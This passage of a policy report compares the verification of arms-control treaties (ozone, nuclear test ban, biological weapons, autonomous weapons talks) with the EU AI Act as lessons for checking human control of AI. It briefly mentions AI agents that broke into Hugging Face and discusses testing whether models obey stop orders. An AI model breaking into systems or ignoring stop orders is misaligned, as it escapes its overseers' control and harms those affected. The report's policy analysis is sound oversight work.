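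But substitutes are only part of the explanation. For many uses of CFCs, they were not ready for sale in 1987, and a firm deadline gave companies a reason to develop them. Substitutes also didn't prevent the later violation. Foam manufacturers had alternatives to CFC-11 long before 2012, but some apparently went back to it anyway. Substitutes made the ban affordable, but somebody still had to detect and stop cheating.

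Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a better test because states have regulated them under both systems. They replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, and they don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol, HFCs counted towards each industrialised country's total emissions, so a country could use more of them if it cut other gases. Developing countries had no limit at all. In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to include HFCs. Most industrialised countries that ratified the amendment must cut their consumption to 15% of a baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to 20% by 2045. The chemicals and the industry were the same under both treaties, but only the Montreal Protocol set specific limits on HFCs for rich and poor countries.

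This is good evidence that treaty design matters, but it does not show that the same design would work for coal or oil. HFCs come from the kind of concentrated industry that made the ozone treaty possible, and paying for new refrigerator factories is far cheaper than paying for a new energy system. Most plausibly, the structure of the industry allowed governments to agree on a strong treaty, and the treaty's design then kept them in the agreement and let them tighten it.

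Harsh penalties seem to have mattered less than either. The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were stricter than the Montreal Protocol's, and Canada avoided them by leaving. States can also leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice, but a country that did so would face trade bans from nearly every other country. Leaving the Paris Agreement triggers no such bans.

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, and most of them are in two countries. But it is closer to fossil fuels in lacking a good substitute. No company can yet sell an equally capable agent that is proven to obey a stop order, and a developer that waited for one would lose a lot of revenue. Trade bans would also be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. A country could refuse access to a foreign model that had failed a control test, much as customs officers can turn back a refrigerator that contains CFCs. But software written or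 products designed with that model might show no trace of it, just as a circuit board might show no trace of the CFC solvent used to clean it.

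## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: scientists asked to design the checks

Scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted past instruments in other countries, a check that the ozone treaty had not provided for. From 1976, governments asked scientists how to check a ban on nuclear test explosions, and from 1992 they asked the same about biological weapons. The nuclear experts designed a monitoring network that now covers the world. The biological experts reviewed 21 possible measures, but the convention on biological weapons still has no system of verification. A rule on human control of AI would raise the same question of how to check compliance, because governments are unlikely to restrict their own companies if they can't tell whether rival countries are doing the same.

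### Why underground tests were hard to check

In 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea were easier to detect, because they produce sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. A bomb buried deep enough releases no debris and can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, vibrations that travel through the Earth. Earthquakes produce seismic waves too. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. But background noise can hide the difference when the signal is weak.

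*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal at that meeting for up to 170 monitoring posts on land. They would have recognised 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (5,000 tonnes of TNT). Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the other 10%. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Weaker monitoring from a distance therefore meant more foreign inspectors on a rival's territory, and the two governments never agreed on how many to allow.

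The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, attribute the exception to the lack of a scientific basis for checking underground tests. With hindsight, the experts had been too pessimistic. Nobody built the network proposed in 1958, but Console notes that it could probably have monitored the world down to magnitude 3 instead of magnitude 4, detecting ground movements a tenth as large. In the three decades after the treaty, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

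Underground explosions became easier to detect partly because governments paid for research. The United States had spent about $450 million on it by 1970. One result was the seismic array, a group of sensors spread over several kilometres or more. A computer adds their recordings with small time delays, which strengthens a signal from one direction and cancels some of the random noise.

### Twenty years of trial runs

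Two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts.

The group's mandate was only to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, centres to process it, and what all this would cost. It did not have to say whether countries should stop testing, which probably made it easier for rivals to take part. Experts from the United States and the Soviet Union attended from the early sessions, as did experts from India, Pakistan and Egypt, whose governments have still not ratified the test ban.

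The experts' first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and supply the full recording only on request. The experts chose this arrangement because stations still sent their data by telex, over the network that weather services used. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the design became the basis of today's system.

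The group then tested its ideas in three worldwide trials, using mostly natural earthquakes:

| Trial | Participation | Data centres | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | 3 | Equipment and procedures needed more standardisation |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | 4 | Full recordings improved the results, and one centre would be better than several |
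| January 1995–early 2000 | 133 stations and 60 countries by the end | 1 | The whole system could run continuously |

The 1991 trial also showed that the software was inadequate. When dozens of stations report signals, somebody has to work out which signals came from the same event. The usual method was to guess a location and search for signals that fitted it. NORSAR's researchers instead wrote a program that laid a grid of 2,562 points over the globe and calculated, for each point and moment, how many of the recorded signals an event there would explain. It declared an event wherever the total was high enough. The third trial used an extended version of this method.

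Participation was voluntary, and each country paid its own costs. The United States spent the most, including on a prototype data centre in Virginia with about 50 staff and a budget of roughly $30 million a year. It later gave the software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in Geneva only in 1994, when the group had existed for almost 18 years, so the negotiators could start from a design that countries had already tried out. They based the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third trial and added 120 auxiliary stations, which help to locate events more precisely. They had much less shared experience with other methods, but added 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. The full design has 321 stations and 16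 laboratories that analyse the air samples. The negotiators left out a dedicated satellite system because of its price.

### What the network can show

Seismic readings also needed calibration. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later suspected that some Soviet tests were well above the limit. But the old, stable rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic energy more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other install instruments close to a test explosion. The two explosions were similar in size, but the same Norwegian station recorded the American one at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. A different type of wave gave better estimates, and according to Ringdal and colleagues, the controversy then ended.

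A government that trusted the uncorrected readings might have wrongly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. Tests of whether AI models obey stop orders are at a similar stage, because no one has yet established which wording of the order best predicts what a model will do in actual use.

The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, reports that over 90% of the network's 337 facilities are running. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. Member states receive the time, place, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours. Radioactive particles or gases may later show that it was nuclear.

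Countries have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. The CTBTO credits the treaty with creating a norm against testing. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States and Britain stopped soon afterwards, all before negotiations began.

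The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), so even a tiny one would be a violation. But according to a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026, the treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. If the network detects nothing, there was probably no explosion above that size, but there may have been a smaller one. Similarly, a series of stop tests without a failure gives only an upper limit on an AI model's failure rate.

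A dispute over a possible test below this limit began the same day. The United States accused China of secretly testing a very small weapon on 22 June 2020, which China denied. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two faint events 12 seconds apart. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. ThePrint reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the data alone could not establish the cause. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks the dispute will be hard to resolve, partly because so much time has passed and no inspectors can visit the site.

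### A working check for a treaty that is not in force

On-site inspections cannot happen yet because the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would then have to approve each inspection.

The test ban's condition for entry into force was a response to the chemical weapons treaty, which needed only 65 ratifications. By the end of the test-ban talks, that treaty had nearly reached 65 without either of the two countries with the largest stocks. Many negotiators wanted the test ban to include all the nuclear powers and the countries close to having the bomb. To avoid naming them one by one, they required ratification by all 44 members of the disarmament conference that had nuclear reactors, which meant that any one of the 44 could block the treaty for everyone.

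India objected to the treaty in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but this could not make India ratify. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified. The treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needed: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

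The Montreal Protocol had handled the same problem better. It needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it originally controlled. That rule ensured most of the large users took part without giving any small or hostile country a veto. A treaty on AI could use a similar condition based on a share of the world's computing power, although the United States alone might then be able to block it.

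The monitoring network operates anyway, because the signatories set up and fund a preparatory organisation, which has nearly 300 staff and costs about $130 million a year. This arrangement is fragile because a government that loses interest can cut its support. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

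The treaty also leaves the final judgement to governments. The data centre in Vienna sends them the raw data and its analysis and can filter out events that look natural, but it does not declare that anyone has cheated. Countries with their own seismologists can check the analysis. This arrangement may have made the system more acceptable to governments that distrust international organisations, but it also means even a clear finding may not lead to an official verdict.

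### Biological weapons: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections or an organisation to carry them out. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action.

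The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be developing medicines and vaccines. Over time, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it from a distance. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described the programme. Researchers who were then able to visit the city mapped the victims' locations and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The programme had produced a physical signal only because of an accident,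 and outsiders needed access to the city to interpret it.

### The 21 measures

In September 1991 the convention's members set up a group of government experts, nicknamed VEREX (short for "verification experts"), to study possible checks "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group held four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993 and identified 21 potential measures (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, *Report*, 1993). Some could be carried out from a distance, such as satellite imaging, declarations by governments and reviews of scientific publications. Others required access to a site, such as interviews, equipment inspections and sampling.

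In a consensus report, the experts found that no single measure could reliably separate banned work from permitted work, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying. For example, satellite images might show a building with unusual security, and a visit might show whether its equipment suited the vaccine the government said it made there.

VEREX had far less opportunity to test its ideas than the nuclear experts did. Its four sessions totalled about eight weeks, and its task was to evaluate measures, not to build and run a system. A few governments later held practice inspections, but there was no worldwide trial. More testing might have shown which combinations of measures worked, or confirmed that none worked well enough, so the short mandate is at most part of the reason for what followed.

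### Why the United States rejected the protocol

VEREX's report led governments in 1995 to open negotiations on a protocol to the convention. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, was to consider measures for "a legally binding instrument", including those that VEREX had examined. More than 50 states regularly took part. By 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages, and the chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a 218-page compromise. The compromise combined declarations by governments, visits to declared facilities, and investigations when one state suspected another.

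On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. His speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gave several reasons:

- Thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities in the United States alone could be relevant, and their number and locations kept changing.
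- Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. Inspectors could visit only a sample of the declared facilities, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.
- Visits could expose commercial secrets. Even a plant's capacity or layout might help a competitor.
- Visits and declarations could also expose American research on defences against biological weapons, the most extensive such programme that any participant had described.

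He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information. He also objected that some states wanted to abolish export controls on biological materials in return for accepting the protocol, and doubted that the US Senate would approve the text.

A rough calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose inspectors visit a random 1% of declared facilities each year and recognise weapons work in one visit out of three. A government that hides its work in a single declared laboratory has about a 3% chance of being caught in ten years. Inspectors would never make a routine visit to an undeclared laboratory.

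The same inspectors would do much better against a large programme. If a government spread its weapons work over 40 declared sites, they would have about a 74% chance of discovering at least one of the sites within ten years. The Soviet programme, which used civilian institutes as cover, was closer to this case. Many supporters of the protocol wanted it mainly to deter such programmes by making governments less sure that they could hide them. Mahley rejected this argument too, saying that random visits, mostly in the wrong countries, would provide nothing like a deterrent, and that even a visit to a facility doing weapons work would almost certainly not find anything useful. If he was right about such visits, the one-in-three rate in the calculation is far too high.

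Mahley's argument about secrecy is harder to assess, because the United States, which made it, also had the most to hide. In September 2001 it emerged that American researchers had built a small germ-production plant from commercially available equipment, to see how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. The project showed that the United States had sensitive defensive work to protect, and it also supported Mahley's point that a dangerous facility need not look unusual.

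The speech ended any realistic chance of agreement. The Acronym Institute (2001) reported that the negotiators could not even agree on a final report for their last session. The United States was probably not the only obstacle, since states that wanted weaker export controls might have blocked the text anyway.

### The working group and an AI proposal

The convention's members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which it had by October 2025, notes that the old negotiating group's mandate remains unaffected, so the talks that collapsed in 2001 have never formally ended.

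The working group was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when Guterres sent it a video message. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he said the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He also warned that AI was making it easier to acquire the means to develop biological weapons.

The United States had offered a different approach in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Guterres's description of the convention more than a year later suggests that its members had not adopted such a system.

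AI could help inspectors choose which few of thousands of laboratories to visit by comparing scientific papers, equipment sales, satellite images and government declarations. But it would need much of the commercial and military information that the United States refused to expose in 2001. Other governments would also have to trust its conclusions. They can examine the nuclear network's raw recordings themselves, but a company is unlikely to let every member of the convention see its production records.

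### What made one ban easier to check

The clearest difference between nuclear tests and biological weapons work is the physical signal. An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves into other countries, and the country responsible cannot stop them, whereas a laboratory growing anthrax may give off nothing that anyone could recognise with a distant instrument.

Purpose also matters much more in biology. The test-ban treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, so inspectors don't need to know why a country set one off. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous germs for medical or protective purposes, so two laboratories could grow the same bacteria in the same kind of tanks, one for a vaccine and the other for a weapon. Because of this dual-use problem, an inspector who sees everything in the building may still not be able to tell what the bacteria are for.

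Many of the chemicals needed to make chemical weapons also have ordinary commercial uses, and chemical companies have trade secrets too, but the treaty on chemical weapons still has regular inspections. Mahley explained that economics limits production of the key ingredients to a fairly small number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive. Inspectors can therefore visit all the declared plants repeatedly, and an undeclared plant with this equipment would look suspicious. Dual use and commercial secrecy make checks harder, but the treaty suggests that these problems are manageable when there are few sites and inspectors know what to look for.

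| Step | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Trials showed that a worldwide network could detect and locate explosions | Experts found that combinations of measures could increase confidence |
| Measure | Any nuclear explosion, though the network is reliable only above about 500 tonnes | No clear measure, because the same work can be legal or illegal |
| Rule | A complete ban, not yet in force | A complete ban, in force since 1975 |
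| Check | A working network, but no on-site inspections | No system of verification |
| Consequence | Mainly publicity and diplomatic pressure | A complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto |

The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, but it has a working system for detecting tests, and most nuclear powers have refrained from testing since the 1990s. The biological weapons ban has been in force for half a century without a way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Two cases can't prove that detection matters more than legal force, because governments also had other reasons to stop testing. But they suggest that a credible check could help human control of AI before a treaty exists.

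AI resembles biology in most of the ways that make checking difficult. The skills an agent needs to repair a computer system also help it break into one, and companies guard the details of their models closely. Training a large model needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders may be able to detect, but detecting them would not show whether the model obeys a stop order. However, frontier AI is closer to chemical weapons in the number of sites to inspect. A few companies develop the most capable models, so inspectors could visit all of them regularly. This advantage disappears once a company releases a model for anyone to download, because copies can then run in thousands of places.

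The Panel's mandate does not cover trials like those of the Group of Scientific Experts, but governments could assign them to a separate technical group without first agreeing on a treaty. This group could ask laboratories in several countries to run the same stop tests on the same model and compare their results. The first trial would probably reveal differences in method, as the seismic trial of 1984 did, and the group could correct them before anyone used the tests to accuse a company or country of breaking a rule.

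## Autonomous weapons: a decade of drafting a rule on human control

Since 2014, governments have also been trying to write human control into international law. Their talks concern autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. For example, a crew might send a drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy any tank it recognises. Diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

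Governments agree that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions to limit civilian harm. They disagree on whether those duties are enough or a new rule should require human control.

### From a campaign phrase to a draft rule

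The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. CCW members agreed that year to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it without specifying who had to control what.

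The members left the phrase out of the 11 guiding principles they adopted in 2019. The principles say that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They refer instead to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life. A government could claim to follow the principles whether a soldier approved each shot or an engineer had tested the software years earlier.

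In 2023 the members asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, calls this wording "carefully crafted". It let the experts draft for three years without agreeing on whether the result would be binding.

In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further, calling for a binding treaty by 2026. Guterres later described machines that can kill without human control as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", WZDM reported. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject every year since 2023. In 2025, 156 states supported the resolution, but the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) was disappointed that it did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating a treaty.

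By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Its central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. States should take measures such as these:

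- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.
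- Keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

Most of these measures would help people direct, constrain or stop a system, the three abilities in the Panel's definition of loss of control. But the text sets no maximum area or duration, and the word "should" makes the measures weaker than the draft's outright prohibitions. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft went further, prohibiting any use without human control and judgement.

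### Control over what?

The experts' last session began on 31 August 2026 and ended in the early hours of 5 September. An automatic transcript of one debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how differently delegations understood control. Suppose the drone crew finds only tanks in the valley and launches, but a column of refugees arrives an hour later.

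Norway, Ireland and Pakistan wanted people to have control over each attack. Somebody would have to judge whether the attack was lawful in the circumstances and be able to call it off if the circumstances changed. These countries did not ask for constant supervision, which Norway's proposed wording explicitly said was unnecessary. But Norway objected to a draft that seemed to treat a decision before launch as sufficient, because the law requires constant care during an attack. Pakistan added that being careful is different from being able to intervene, since a diligent commander might still launch a weapon that nobody could restrain.

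The ICRC emphasised limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates. It argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. If the crew had limited the drone to 20 minutes, it would have finished before the refugees arrived. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Nigeria, Egypt and Portugal were among the states that wanted to limit how many attacks a weapon could make on its own.

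Israel considered it enough for people to exercise control beforehand, through system design, operating limits and mission planning. The United States also wanted measures taken before use to count. Canada and the United Kingdom accepted that control could be indirect, though both stressed human judgement about the law. Israel and Canada regarded the listed measures as options that depend on the context, whereas the ICRC considered all of them necessary. At a meeting the following week, Russia supported human control but wanted each state to decide its form (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

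Delegations also argued over the order of the words. Israel thought "human judgement and control" suggested continuous human control over the weapon's operation, and preferred "control and human judgement". Pakistan replied that if only the judgement was described as human, readers might think that a machine could control itself. The chair had proposed Israel's preferred order as a compromise, and the final report appears to keep it.

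### The case for a flexible standard

Supporters of a flexible standard say the law should require a lawful result and let armed forces choose how to achieve it. Singapore gave the example of air defence against missiles that arrive within seconds. Nobody could intervene meaningfully in that time, so a duty to keep people able to act throughout the operation might rule out a system that saves lives. Israel argued that the law of armed conflict does not require a human determination for each use. Britain argued that focusing on a single moment could lead negotiators to overlook other controls during a weapon's development and use.

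Russia also said that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm from attacks, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies. In 2025 the United States argued against "human control" as a legal term (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). According to ThePrint, both the United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient.

The missile example is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weaker one against the Norwegian proposal, under which the only time people need to be able to act is when the law requires a new judgement. There is little time to make one when intercepting a missile, but there are two hours in the example of the drone in the valley. It would also be hard to show that a government had breached a standard that left everything to the context, because the government could usually argue that the context justified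 less control.

### How the consensus rule weakened the text

Support for a treaty grew quickly as the deadline approached. In September 2025, 42 states backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which called for negotiations based on the draft. The number had risen to more than 70 by March 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, including 70 full members of the convention, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

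Meanwhile the text became weaker. On the last day of the September session, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, adds that each country brought roughly ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with their changes. Human Rights Watch found that the negotiators also dropped references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to making systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

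France later listed the missing elements, which included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from earlier that week, had urged governments to keep that provision. It was the part of the draft closest to the Panel's concern about agents that depart from their instructions.

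Seventy members could have adopted the stronger text by majority vote, but decisions required consensus, so the outcome depended on what the most reluctant members would accept. The American delegation, however, praised the agreement on the definition and on human judgement as a significant achievement, and said that the remaining questions only needed more time.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By its midpoint, 98 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument or were open to them, according to a campaign count in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed over the week:

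| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

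Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version and gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to do the work. The members will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding, and any of them can block that decision too. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

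The supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them outside the convention.

Even a binding version of the December 2025 draft would have been difficult to enforce. It gave inspectors no figures to check, and states would have reviewed their own weapons and investigated their own incidents. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data. In the same transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose. This would make enforcement easier in one respect, because inspectors would not have to prove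 intent, which is very difficult with biological weapons. But a software update could enable a drone to attack on its own without changing its appearance.

### The strike on the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time.

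Press reports citing American officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

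These statements may not contradict each other. If an old database had listed the school as a military building, software could have put it on a list of targets and an officer could have approved the list. The software would have worked as designed and a human would have made the final decision, but the officer might have had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. No public evidence confirms that this happened. To find out, investigators would need the database entry, the software's output, any warnings and a record of how long the officer spent on the decision. The military and its contractors control most of that evidence.

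The speed of the campaign does not settle the question either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have shared the work and prepared some of the targets long before the war.

The traceability requirement that negotiators deleted in September was meant to help with this kind of reconstruction. But it might not have applied to Maven. The draft covered only weapons that can attack without human intervention, so a system that recommends targets for a person to approve would not be covered.

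### What the Panel may not study

The Panel cannot fill this gap, because its mandate covers only non-military matters. It can examine how loan officers or doctors respond to an AI system's recommendations, but not how military officers do. A targeting system in which a person approves each strike can therefore fall outside both the weapons talks and the Panel's work.

The exclusion matters partly because military and civilian customers use the same general-purpose models, such as Claude. The Panel's findings on stop orders, misalignment or tired reviewers could therefore be relevant to armed forces too, but it is hard to know how far they apply. A military may use a modified model with different instructions and secret data, and even a few changed sentences can greatly alter how a model responds to a stop order. The Panel is not allowed to investigate those differences or use a military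 failure as evidence of a problem that civilian users might share.

A law based on the Panel's findings could have the same gap. A country might require a developer to pass a control test before it sells a model to a bank, but not before it sells the same model to an air force. Governments could extend the test to military customers, but they would need evidence about military use from a source other than the Panel.

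Excluding military AI probably also made the Panel easier for governments to accept, since many guard their military programmes closely. In Geneva, major military powers have resisted binding rules on human control of weapons for more than a decade. If the Panel had covered weapons, the same disputes might have spread to its work on civilian AI.

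## The European Union: a legal duty of oversight and a scientific panel that can raise alerts

The European Union passed binding rules for civilian AI in 2024, whereas governments have spent years in Geneva drafting a rule on human control of weapons that is still not binding. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems and places separate duties on the developers of the most capable models. It also lets a panel of scientists formally warn the regulator about those models, which is the closest existing example of advice on AI that can lead to a penalty.

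### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mostly by use. Annex III lists uses such as assessing loan applicants, ranking job candidates and assisting judges or the police. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. A general-purpose programming agent is normally on neither list, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

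The provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a bank's loan officers would have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
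- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The officers do not have to approve every loan. The Act requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

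Article 14 sets no numerical standards for oversight. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks" and people to be enabled to carry it out "as appropriate and proportionate". An inspector could check whether a stop button exists, but the article does not specify how fast the system must halt or how many bad decisions the people overseeing it must catch.

### Late standards and a later deadline

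The Act leaves such details to technical standards. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirement. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write these standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still opposed postponing the Act that September and insisted that the standards had to be ready, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a postponement, largely because the standards were not ready. The member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise with the European Parliament on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament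 and of the Council* (2026).

The duty of oversight will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives both dates. Before those dates, no authority can fine a company for breaching Article 14. For a large company, the maximum fine will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

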